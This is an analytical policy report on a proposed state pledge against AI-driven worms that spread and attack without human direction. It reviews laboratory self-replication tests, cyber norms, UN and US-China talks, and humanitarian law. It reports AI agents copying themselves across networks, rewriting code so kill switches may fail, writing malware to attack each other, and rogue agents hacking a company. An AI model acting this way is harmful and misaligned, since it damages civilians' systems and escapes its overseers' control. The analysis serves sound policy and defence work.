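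Small models can already perform many of the steps, but they fail to complete the whole sequence because they make mistakes. According to 量子位, the hardest step for an automated program is getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, where incompatible software can cause one error after another.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out that the estimate relies on an index of general capability, which does not translate directly into success at attacks. Even matching GLM-5.2 would show only that a small model could spread among devices that require no login.

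### How near is the threat?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, dismissed the Anthropic study. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

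The first two objections are reasonable responses to the fear that an AI might choose to escape and multiply. They matter little for a pledge about weapons, because a state that used such a worm would launch it and order it to spread. Agents also do not always need that order. *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer security response team, ThaiCERT, describes a simulated test in August 2026. Several agents received conflicting programming jobs on the same virtual machine without knowing about one another. Within four hours, they had written self-replicating malware to attack one another.

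Kurtzer's objection about passwords is stronger, because a worm that cannot break in is of little use as a weapon. But the objection applies only to the Anthropic test, since the Toronto and Palisade experiments both required a break-in.

Other sceptics point to the size of the files. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts commenting on the Palisade study said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, thought the most powerful models currently need far too many resources to copy themselves. This is a good argument against a worm built on a leading model, but a weaker one against the Toronto worm, whose model runs within 80 gigabytes of GPU memory and needs to be copied only to machines with a suitable GPU. The Toronto network had no alarms, but a transfer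 of that size could still set one off in a well-run network.

The Toronto worm also left regular patterns of behaviour that monitoring software could learn to recognise and investigators could use later. Guan and colleagues say they deliberately left out concealment, and that an attacker could use the model's reasoning to hide the worm as well as to break in. This is plausible, but they did not test how well it would work.

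The hardest objection to answer is that real networks have defences. Guan and colleagues recommend some existing defences, such as dividing a network into segments and checking every request for access, because these would slow an AI-driven worm. They argue that the weaknesses they planted remain widespread in companies. They also cite ARTEMIS, an AI system that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a university's live network. But ARTEMIS relied on commercial models and did not copy itself, and a 2025 assessment they cite found that none of 17 models could complete an attack against state-of-the-art defences.

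The AI systems that have been shown to break into real networks do not spread, and AI has been shown to spread only on networks without defences. It is reasonable to expect someone to combine the two capabilities, especially a state with skilled operators and time to prepare. It is not known how far the resulting worm would get against a well-defended target.

David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the worm was a "wake-up call" for people working on countermeasures. He was not directly involved in the work, though the paper thanks him for feedback. The work can be a serious warning even if such a worm could not yet spread widely across the internet.

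### The evidence and the pledge

The table below compares the tests with the four elements of the pledge. Palisade's result is marked "unclear" under "adaptation" because the success rates alone do not show whether an agent changed its attack to suit each target.

| Test | Spreads by itself | Selects targets by itself | Adapts its attack by itself | No human direction after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
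| Toronto worm | Yes | Yes, among machines it could reach | Yes | Yes, for seven days |
| Palisade | Yes, to prepared machines | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Fudan | Copied itself without a break-in | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, eight machines | Yes, directed from a separate server | Yes, within the test network | No, it adapted only the set-up | Yes |

Only the Toronto worm meets the whole definition. It is weakest at choosing targets, because its goal was to take over as many machines as possible and it never had to distinguish an air-defence system from a hospital. That ability would matter more to bystanders than any other part of the worm. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state wanting precision could in principle add it, but they did not try to do so.

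Six researchers built this worm with 30 GPUs and a freely available model. A capable state could very likely build one too, so the pledge would already require it to give something up. It is less certain what the state would give up. Human operators may still be the better choice for a planned attack on a well-guarded network, while an AI-driven worm would be most useful against large numbers of poorly maintained machines, many of them civilian.

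### Outside the laboratory

All these tests took place under researchers' control, and they do not show that anybody has released an AI-driven worm in the wild. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and also treated the Toronto worm as a laboratory result. The paper's summary of real incidents includes AI agents that crossed the boundaries set for them and worms in software packages, but its entry for adaptive worms covers only laboratory machines. The review is mainly about hidden instructions in AI agents, so it cannot settle whether a state has secretly used an AI-driven worm.

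The closest real cases lack at least one of the pledge's elements. Guan and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which an AI agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People made four to six important decisions in each operation, and the agent did not spread by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that AI agents also entered outside systems during the company's security tests, but these break-ins were not worms.

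### How much more damage?

Halstead and Righetti asked experts how AI that helps people build conventional worms might change the damage worms cause. If such help became widely available, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 would roughly triple. Their median estimate of total expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

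These figures are informed guesses from a small group, and they do not carry over directly to AI-driven worms. A worm that adapts could reach machines that a conventional one would miss, but the Toronto results suggest it would spread far more slowly and leave defenders more time. The experts disagreed about which rules for releasing and safeguarding AI models would reduce the risk most. They assumed that many people have access to the technology, and one state's promise about its own weapons would not change that access.

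## Who has proposed such restraint, and what have governments said?

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have made this pledge. The nearest official statement came after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not apply this to malware, and an officer who approved and released a worm would satisfy the condition. Researchers and campaigners have made proposals closer to the pledge, but each sets a different limit.

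### Rules for a responsible worm

Two large hacking operations prompted the earliest of these proposals. Russian operators had put a back door into SolarWinds software, then disabled almost all the copies without using them. Chinese operators had installed back doors on every vulnerable Microsoft Exchange server they could find, with passwords so easy to guess that criminals could use them too. In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) concluded that governments should stop objecting to hacking in general and object to careless methods instead. They wanted the United States to offer Russia and China reciprocal agreements not to use such methods.

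The article proposes six norms. States should:

- test their tools before use
- avoid indiscriminate targeting
- stay away from prohibited targets at every stage of an operation, including the machines they only pass through
- constrain automation
- keep criminals out of their back doors
- put their operators under political and technical oversight

Under the norm on automation, a worm should have clear limits on where it can go, and its operator should be able to stop it at any time with a built-in kill switch. The worm should also check each machine it reaches and withhold its effects from prohibited targets, which is why Adams and colleagues write that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm".

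This norm is close to the opposite of the pledge. It would prohibit NotPetya, which the pledge would not, and it would permit an AI-driven worm that chose its own targets and adapted its attacks, as long as the worm stayed within its boundaries and its operators could stop it. In 2021, a smarter worm meant one with better built-in checks. The Toronto worm was smarter in a different way, and it sometimes rewrote its own code, so a built-in kill switch might not survive.

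In a critique of the six norms, DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, points out that malware sometimes has to work in networks with no outside connection, where automation is essential. Less automation can also make a weapon less potent, so states would find it hard to settle on how much to give up. The pledge addresses this problem more simply, by ruling out one combination of abilities and leaving all other automation unrestricted. But the states that most want to attack isolated networks would still lose a capability they value.

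DGAP also doubts that outsiders can recognise responsible behaviour. An attacker who selects targets carefully may be trying to spare bystanders, or may only want to avoid detection. That objection is weaker against the pledge, which does not depend on motives. DGAP would prefer states to declare certain targets off limits, such as critical infrastructure, and to put defence ahead of offence. A state could make such a declaration alone, as it could the pledge, but it would then need weapons that can recognise the forbidden targets, and nobody has yet demonstrated this ability in an AI-driven worm.

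### A norm against indiscriminate damage

In response to the harm that NotPetya did, Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021) of Leiden University propose in *Limiting Viral Spread* that states design cyber operations to "prevent them from indiscriminately inflicting damage". The norm would apply to operations below the threshold of armed conflict, where the laws of war offer bystanders little protection. It would count destroyed data as damage, even if nothing physical broke.

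A state would review each operation before launch. For ordinary weapons, lawyers distinguish between those that are indiscriminate by nature and those that somebody uses indiscriminately. Kaminska and colleagues argue that this distinction does not hold for an automated worm, because its makers decide at the design stage how it will behave. Reviewers can therefore judge its use from the code, and victims can do the same afterwards by analysing the copies they recover.

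The paper applies this test to the two best-known worms. NotPetya fails because it released its payload without checking what kind of system it had reached. Stuxnet spread widely but passes because it made that check first. A state whose worm does indiscriminate damage because of a coding error still breaks this norm, even if it didn't intend the damage.

An AI-driven worm with a payload as selective as Stuxnet's would comply, even if no person directed it after release. Kaminska and colleagues deliberately left autonomy aside and called the debate about AI-enabled attacks "relatively overhyped", arguing that existing automation already served most attackers. That was a fair judgment in 2021. But their review works only if the design determines what the worm will do, and an AI-driven worm's model devises attacks after release. Reviewers could still examine a fixed check that determines whether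 the payload runs, but they could only estimate how the worm would get into machines and what it might break on the way.

The same paper mentions a 2019 norm from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel of experts, that nobody should commandeer the public's devices for botnets (networks of hijacked machines) "or for similar purposes". Kaminska and colleagues think the last phrase might extend to worms like NotPetya. That phrase fits the Toronto worm better, because it ran its AI model on its victims' processors.

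### Red lines on AI itself

Other proposals address AI in general and treat malware as one danger among many. In March 2024, a group of leading AI scientists, including Chinese and American researchers, met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do, two of which are relevant to worms. One is copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other is autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

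These lines limit what a system is capable of, so they would forbid building an AI-driven worm as well as releasing one. They would also bind companies, which would have to demonstrate that their models could not cross the lines. Both requirements go much further than the pledge. However, the line on cyberattacks might not cover a worm that only spied, because such a worm might cause no serious loss, while the pledge makes no exception for spying.

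The line on copying is now out of date. Some of the systems in the Fudan University tests have since copied themselves without human help, and the Toronto worm ran on an open-weight model. Governments can still promise not to use this capability, although they can no longer prevent it because it is already publicly available.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gathered much wider support, with more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signing it. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and have since updated its explanatory text. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

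The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. It does offer examples, three of which could apply to worms:

- A ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Like the pledge, this concerns release. But it covers only agents that threaten critical infrastructure, and a government could maintain that a release it had ordered was controlled.
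- A ban on developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A government that orders a worm to spread has arguably authorised every copy. The 2024 statement is stricter here, because it also requires human assistance, and a worm by definition copies itself without any.
- A ban on developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. An AI-driven worm with no central server would probably break this rule.

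Z.ai is one of the signatories, and its GLM-5.2 went further than any other open-weight model in Anthropic's self-replication test. A company can evidently support red lines in general while its own products approach one of the campaign's examples. The campaign may need to leave the details open to keep its broad support.

The table compares the proposals on three cases. The middle column describes an AI-driven worm that nobody directs after release but whose payload activates only at its intended target.

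| Proposal | Conventional worm like NotPetya | Undirected AI-driven worm with a precise payload | Building a worm without releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Not covered | Banned | Not covered |
| "Constrain Automation" norm, 2021 | Banned | Permitted with boundaries and a working kill switch | Not covered |
| Norm against indiscriminate damage, 2021 | Banned | Permitted | Not covered |
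| IDAIS red lines, 2024 | Not covered | Banned | Banned if the worm uses AI |
| Examples from the 2025 campaign | Not covered | Unclear, since a state may say it authorised the copying | Banned for some AI systems |

The proposals from cyber security specialists would have stopped the worst worm on record but would allow a careful AI-driven one. The reverse is true of the proposals from the AI field. A state that wanted to prevent both kinds of harm could combine the pledge with the Leiden norm, since the two would not conflict.

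### The UN's norms on cyber operations

Governments have publicly voiced concern about runaway malware since NotPetya. Britain condemned the worm's "indiscriminate design", and the White House called the attack reckless. In 2020, two drafts of a report by the first UN working group on cyber security listed growing automation and autonomy in cyber operations as a specific concern. Kaminska and colleagues record that Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported the passage. The Dutch warned that the people who launch such operations cannot control them.

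States had identified almost exactly the problem that the pledge addresses, but they could not agree to mention it in the final report of March 2021, which could include only what every state accepted. The passage was dropped, and the concern moved to a separate summary by the chair, which committed nobody.

The 11 voluntary norms of 2015 cover malware only indirectly. One is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law. Another is that they should try to prevent malicious tools from proliferating. A worm that was aimed at a military network but accidentally damaged a hospital would not clearly violate the norm on infrastructure. None of the norms deals with autonomy or human direction.

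The second working group, whose talks ended in July 2025, agreed to hand its work to a permanent UN body called the Global Mechanism. Like the working group, the new body decides by consensus, so a single government could block a norm on AI-driven worms.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have gone further in agreements about military AI in general. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November. Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, lists its ten measures, none of which is legally binding. The declaration defines military AI broadly enough to include payroll and recruitment software, so it also covers AI malware held by militaries, although none of the measures mentions cyber weapons.

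Several of the declaration's measures would be hard to satisfy with an AI-driven worm. It says states should be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves, give each system a well-defined use, and test it throughout its life. If a system continues to learn, they should also make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded, which a government can hardly do for copies of a worm scattered across foreign networks. However, the declaration refers to military organisations, and a civilian intelligence agency could argue that it does not apply to the agency's own worms.

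In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its 20 principles, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The United States and China both declined. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed an earlier, vaguer text. According to a UN researcher who advised on the process, some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even though these were not binding either.

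The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command and control. Dawn's account mentions no principle on malware, so they would apply to a worm only if a state regarded it as a weapon. Even then, human responsibility is a weaker requirement than human direction, because a minister can accept responsibility for a worm that no person is directing.

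The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments at the summit were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. Any state that considered making the pledge alone would have the same fear.

In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting devoted to military AI, over three days in Geneva. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend and that most of the discussion concerned conventional military operations. Participants considered options ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the meeting reached no consensus. The voluntary option has the same form as the pledge on worms, but it would not prohibit a worm that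 destroys data without killing anyone.

In September 2026, 128 countries reached consensus in Geneva on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons after more than a decade of negotiation, according to *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor. Human rights groups complained that the text weakened protections for civilians.

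The summary describes the subject as "killer robots", systems capable of lethal action without human control. Most malware doesn't fit that description. A worm built to disable a hospital or a power grid could arguably be a lethal weapon, but one built to spy or to wipe office computers plainly isn't. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of support for restraint in cyberspace.

### What the United States and China discussed

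Concerns about cyber security led the United States and China to agree to talks on AI in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), calls this the turning point. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to share best practices and keep such models away from non-state actors, a category that includes criminals and terrorists. This purpose does not limit what either government may do itself.

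Autonomous attacks became a higher priority over the summer. Chen reported for Reuters on 4 September that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. One of Chen's anonymous sources said that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks.

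Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that curbing autonomous cyberattacks was at the top of the American list for the talks. Beijing reportedly wanted to reopen export controls on advanced chips. The Nikkei Asia and Reuters reports both relied on unnamed sources, and American officials denied that the AI meeting Reuters described was planned. If the sources were right, the United States raised these attacks as a danger from companies' models. Neither report mentions a proposal to limit the malware that governments deploy.

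The White House announced two AI results from Xi's visit to Washington in late September: a regular dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both results from the Chinese side. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They reached no treaty or accord on AI weapons, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without any formal AI agreement.

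If a worm escaped, one government could use the incident channel to tell the other that the infections were not an attack, or to ask whether the other was responsible. But Berkowitz points out that neither side has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. A government that reported its own runaway worm would also admit that it had released one.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said shortly before the Shenzhen meeting that the United States expected the dialogue to produce an exchange of methods for testing models and a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither measure deals with the two governments' own weapons.

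After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent went further, saying in an interview quoted by AsiaOne that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is the closest the two governments have come to the subject of the pledge, but it leaves three large gaps. Many cyber operations are neither major nor openly military. Spying, the most common kind, may not count as military action. And Bessent spoke of human involvement when an operation is launched, whereas the pledge concerns what happens after launch.

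The status of the understanding is also uncertain. AsiaOne's report relies on what Bessent told CNBC and quotes no joint text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It is therefore unclear whether it covers cyberspace, and either government could later deny that it does.

### Firm commitments or a technical exchange?

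Analysts disagree about how much these talks should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests that the governments define red lines on several matters, including AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both proposals, think the proposals are too ambitious. They want specialists from the two governments to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing specific risks, including offensive cyber capabilities. The two sides would not trade concessions. Red lines might follow once the two countries had rebuilt a minimum of trust, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms" for now.

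Experience supports some of this caution. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames that mismatch for the lack of progress and likewise recommends a narrow agenda that begins with testing. Singer would reject any deal that traded chips for safety commitments, but a demand for limits on cyber weapons could easily lead Beijing to propose one, given what it reportedly wanted in September.

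A technical exchange can help companies find dangerous abilities in a model before they release it, but it has little to offer on state-built worms. Military and intelligence agencies build their malware in secret and will not show a rival how they test it. Better testing of commercial models would also not stop a government from using an open-weight model already in circulation. If governments are to accept limits on their own conduct, one of them eventually has to state what it will not do.

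The Brookings argument is against a negotiated deal, in which each side's restraint depends on the other's, so it doesn't rule out a unilateral pledge. As a possible model for future understandings, MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say each government had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. A state could adopt the pledge on worms in the same way, without waiting for the talks to produce results.

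The comparison makes the cyber pledge look easier to make than it is. Neither leader had much to gain from letting a machine decide on nuclear war, so they gave up little by promising not to. An AI-driven worm might have real military or intelligence uses, and a government that gave it up would want reasons that were good enough even if its rivals made no matching promise.

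## What does international law already forbid?

A state that made the pledge would partly be promising to obey existing law. International humanitarian law forbids a worm that destroys whatever it reaches, but it does not forbid every AI-driven worm. It also applies only during armed conflict, and states carry out most of their cyber operations outside armed conflict.

### The rules in armed conflict

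International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold this law, says its basic rules are straightforward and apply in cyberspace.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian property. A worm that chooses its own targets must be able to tell the two apart. Stuxnet could recognise its one intended target, but the Toronto worm never had to make this distinction.

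A related rule bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not aimed at a specific military target and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Even a worm aimed at a military network could break this rule by spreading to a hospital that uses the same supplier.

Proportionality permits some harm to civilians, as long as the attacker does not expect it to be excessive compared with the military advantage. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) adds that attackers must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects, including indirect ones. A commander who orders an air strike estimates the harm around one target, but one who releases a worm would have to estimate the harm from its entire spread, across networks that nobody has mapped. The treaty rule also covers only deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Most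 of NotPetya's estimated cost was business lost by the victims' customers, which might not count.

Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend is the hardest to reconcile with an autonomous worm, because nobody is monitoring the attack and able to stop it. The law does permit weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, but a shell lands within minutes of being fired. A worm may keep choosing targets for months, long after the commander's information is out of date.

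### Indiscriminate by nature, or only in some uses?

A state may never use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. It may keep a weapon that is indiscriminate only in some uses, but its commanders must judge each attack.

*The Regulation of Cyber Weapons* (Tsagourias and Biggio, 2022) argues that whether a weapon is lawful depends on its design and its normal, expected and intended use. It considers malware inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a military target, or if it has uncontrollable effects on civilians. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by international law experts, sets a similar test. The experts thought that malware like Stuxnet would pass because it damages only specific enemy equipment, even though it spreads through civilian systems, and Tsagourias and Biggio agree. Spreading widely therefore does not make a worm unlawful if it does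 little harm on the way.

NotPetya is the opposite case under the test of intended use, because the attackers released it through ordinary companies' tax software. Kaminska and colleagues reach a similar result from the code alone. Its status is still open to argument, since the same code would have destroyed only military computers if released inside a sealed military network. A defender could therefore say that the fault lay in how the attackers used the code, not in the code itself. Wherever the fault lay, the attack was unlawful if humanitarian law applied to it, and it arguably did, since Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014.

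An AI-driven worm with a fixed check on its payload would probably pass the same test as Stuxnet. If the model also chose which targets to destroy, the worm's legality would depend on how reliably the model chose them. Tsagourias and Biggio recommend that malware be able to destroy or deactivate itself, and that it have command and control so that operators can follow its path and stop unintended attacks. The pledge would go further by requiring people to direct the worm, not merely be able to stop it.

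*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper published by the Australian Army's research centre, raises fewer objections to autonomy. It treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance. It argues that the makers of an offensive tool can design it to be lawful because they generally know its effects beforehand. This argument fits Stuxnet better than a worm that devises its own attacks, and the paper warns that AI makes unintended effects more likely.

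### Does deleting data count as an attack?

The strictest of these rules apply only to "attacks", which the law defines as acts of violence. There is growing agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if the people launching it expect it to kill or injure people or damage objects, according to ICRC legal adviser Wen Zhou (2026) in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*. It is less clear whether the rules also cover operations that only disable systems or delete data, and no humanitarian law treaty explicitly mentions data.

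Under the *Tallinn Manual*, interference with a computer system counts as damage only if somebody has to replace components or reinstall the system, so deleting data is not enough. Tsagourias and Biggio find this too narrow. They conclude that Shamoon, malware that deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, would not even count as a weapon under the manual's definition. NotPetya probably would, since victims such as Maersk had to reinstall their systems.

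Zhou warns that leaving civilian data unprotected would create "a significant protection gap". For example, a worm that erased a country's pension records could do great harm without damaging any machines. One argument for the narrow reading is that disabling a command system with malware is usually more humane than bombing the building, and an army might go back to bombing if the law treated every deletion as an attack.

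Whichever reading is right, parties to a conflict must respect medical services at all times and take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. A worm that only copied secrets would not count as an attack under any of these readings, but the pledge would still cover it.

### How could a reviewer test such a worm?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Tsagourias and Biggio note that some parties to the protocol do not carry out these legal reviews, while the United States and Israel, which are not parties, do. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty binds every state.

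A government could avoid reviewing a worm that only deletes data by arguing that it is not a weapon. The US Air Force closed this loophole in its own rules with a 2011 instruction that requires reviews of "cyber capabilities" as well as weapons. These capabilities include software meant to disrupt an adversary's systems or data.

Testing is harder because reviewers often know little about the target network, and simulations cannot reproduce everything a worm will encounter. Tattersall and Copeland, two lawyers with military backgrounds, propose a method in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021). Reviewers would first examine how predictable and adaptable the software is, what safeguards it has, and how it interacts with its surroundings and its operators. They would then define its normal or expected use and judge whether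 the software is lawful when used that way. For a worm, this could mean approving it for one kind of network and banning its use anywhere else.

Reviewers can read a fixed check line by line, but they can only sample a model's behaviour. If a worm does nothing forbidden in n independent trials, reviewers can be 95 percent confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Even after 15 clean runs, as many as the Toronto experiment had in total, the true rate could still be nearly one in five.

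The reviewers would need about 30,000 error-free trials to show with the same confidence that a worm misidentifies fewer than one target in 10,000. At that rate, a worm that reached 100,000 machines, as Stuxnet did, would still make about ten mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the test machines resemble the real ones, which the reviewers cannot know.

Adaptation also complicates review. Tsagourias and Biggio think a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change significantly alters its properties or functions, and that otherwise a check by the commander before use is enough. Neither safeguard works for changes a worm makes after release. Reviewers could approve limits on those changes, but they would need confidence that the worm could not remove the limits, and the Toronto researchers lacked that confidence in their own worm.

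Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, suggests four precautions for autonomous cyber tools:

- **Reconnaissance:** The state maps the adversary's network in advance. This helps with a chosen target, but not with machines that a worm discovers for itself.
- **Coordination:** The tool relies on more than one system, often including one that watches it. With a worm, the watching system would have to travel to each infected machine, where the worm might interfere with it.
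- **Repairs:** The state helps to fix unintended damage where it can. A government that offered victims a patch for its own secret worm would come close to confessing.
- **Review:** Planners regularly check how the tool performs in the field. They cannot do this if the worm has no way to report back.

These measures suit a supervised tool on a known network much better than they suit a worm operating without supervision. Outsiders also cannot check whether a government took them, because states do not publish their reviews. Tsagourias and Biggio call weapons review "a weak form of regulation" for cyber weapons.

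### Outside armed conflict

The ICRC's position paper for the UN's earlier cyber talks covers only operations in armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but a cyber operation generally counts as force only if it does harm comparable to that of a conventional weapon. Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges, may have met that threshold, but a worm that spied on office computers would not. Three weaker rules remain for operations below the threshold, and states disagree about each.

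The first dispute concerns sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Margulies describes two camps. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project, and Liis Vihul argue that intruding on another state's territory can be unlawful in itself, even without force. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor regard sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, not a rule that a state can break. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took a similar view in 2018. The African Union's 2024 common position treats sovereignty as a rule and sets no minimum level of harm for a violation. A state's worm would therefore break the law on the African view as soon as it entered a foreign machine, while the same infection may break no rule on the British view.

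The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters that the other may decide freely, such as its economic policy or its choice of government. Most worm attacks would not involve such coercion. NotPetya, for example, halted a Danish company's business, but nobody was trying to force Denmark to do anything.

Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it considers this a legal obligation in cyberspace, while New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced. Even where the duty is binding, it mainly concerns harm done by others, so it might require a country with many infected machines to help clean them, but it adds little to the duties of a state that releases a worm.

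Margulies argues that states should take feasible precautions below the threshold too, but concedes that this duty is only emerging. He also argues that if a state's lawful self-defence spilled over into a third country's networks, even by accident, it would be an unlawful use of force against that country. This matters because states may be tempted to use autonomous tools to strike back at hackers automatically. The Australian paper considers such counterattacks the hardest case, since the software would have to make complex legal and factual judgments that people normally make. The pledge has no exception for defence, so it would forbid a worm that counterattacks automatically.

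### Recent statements on autonomy

Few governments have a public policy on autonomous cyber operations. The US directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes them. Vignard's 2017 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, reports that the drafters left them out to avoid delay, not on principle. The UN discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate groups, and neither human control nor Article 36 came up in the cyber talks she reviewed. In 2021, a US commission on AI and national security urged the government to issue "a declaratory policy that addresses the use of AI in cyber operations". A pledge on worms could be part of such a policy.

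At the first substantive session of the UN's Global Mechanism in July 2026, several delegations warned that AI could increase the speed, scale and potential harm of cyber operations. ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) called on states to consider whether existing law provides sufficient safeguards against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, or "whether additional limits are needed". The ICRC has not said what those limits should be.

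Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC are leading consultations on how humanitarian law applies to cyber operations. They published a draft text in April 2026 and aim to finish it by the end of the year. Zhou says this work focuses on current problems and treats greater autonomy as a broader trend.

Statements about autonomous weapons in general go further. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported a call to ban "unpredictable autonomous weapons", whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they use. A destructive AI-driven worm could fit that description, though a worm that only spies would not. On 24 November, the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Her principle resembles the pledge, but it too concerns war.

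### What the pledge would add

The table applies the law to an AI-driven worm that nobody directs after release.

| What the worm does | Existing law | What the pledge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys whatever it reaches, in war | Illegal | Little, since it repeats an existing ban |
| Destroys only military equipment after a reliable check, in war | Probably legal | A new restriction |
| Deletes civilian data, in war | Disputed | A ban that does not depend on what counts as an attack |
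| Damages foreign computers, outside armed conflict | Depends on the severity and on a state's view of sovereignty | A clear rule at every level of harm |
| Only spies, in war or peace | No agreed general ban | A new restriction |

The pledge would add the most to existing law in peacetime, when the law is weakest and states conduct most of their cyber operations. In war, it would mainly rule out worms that a careful commander might lawfully use.

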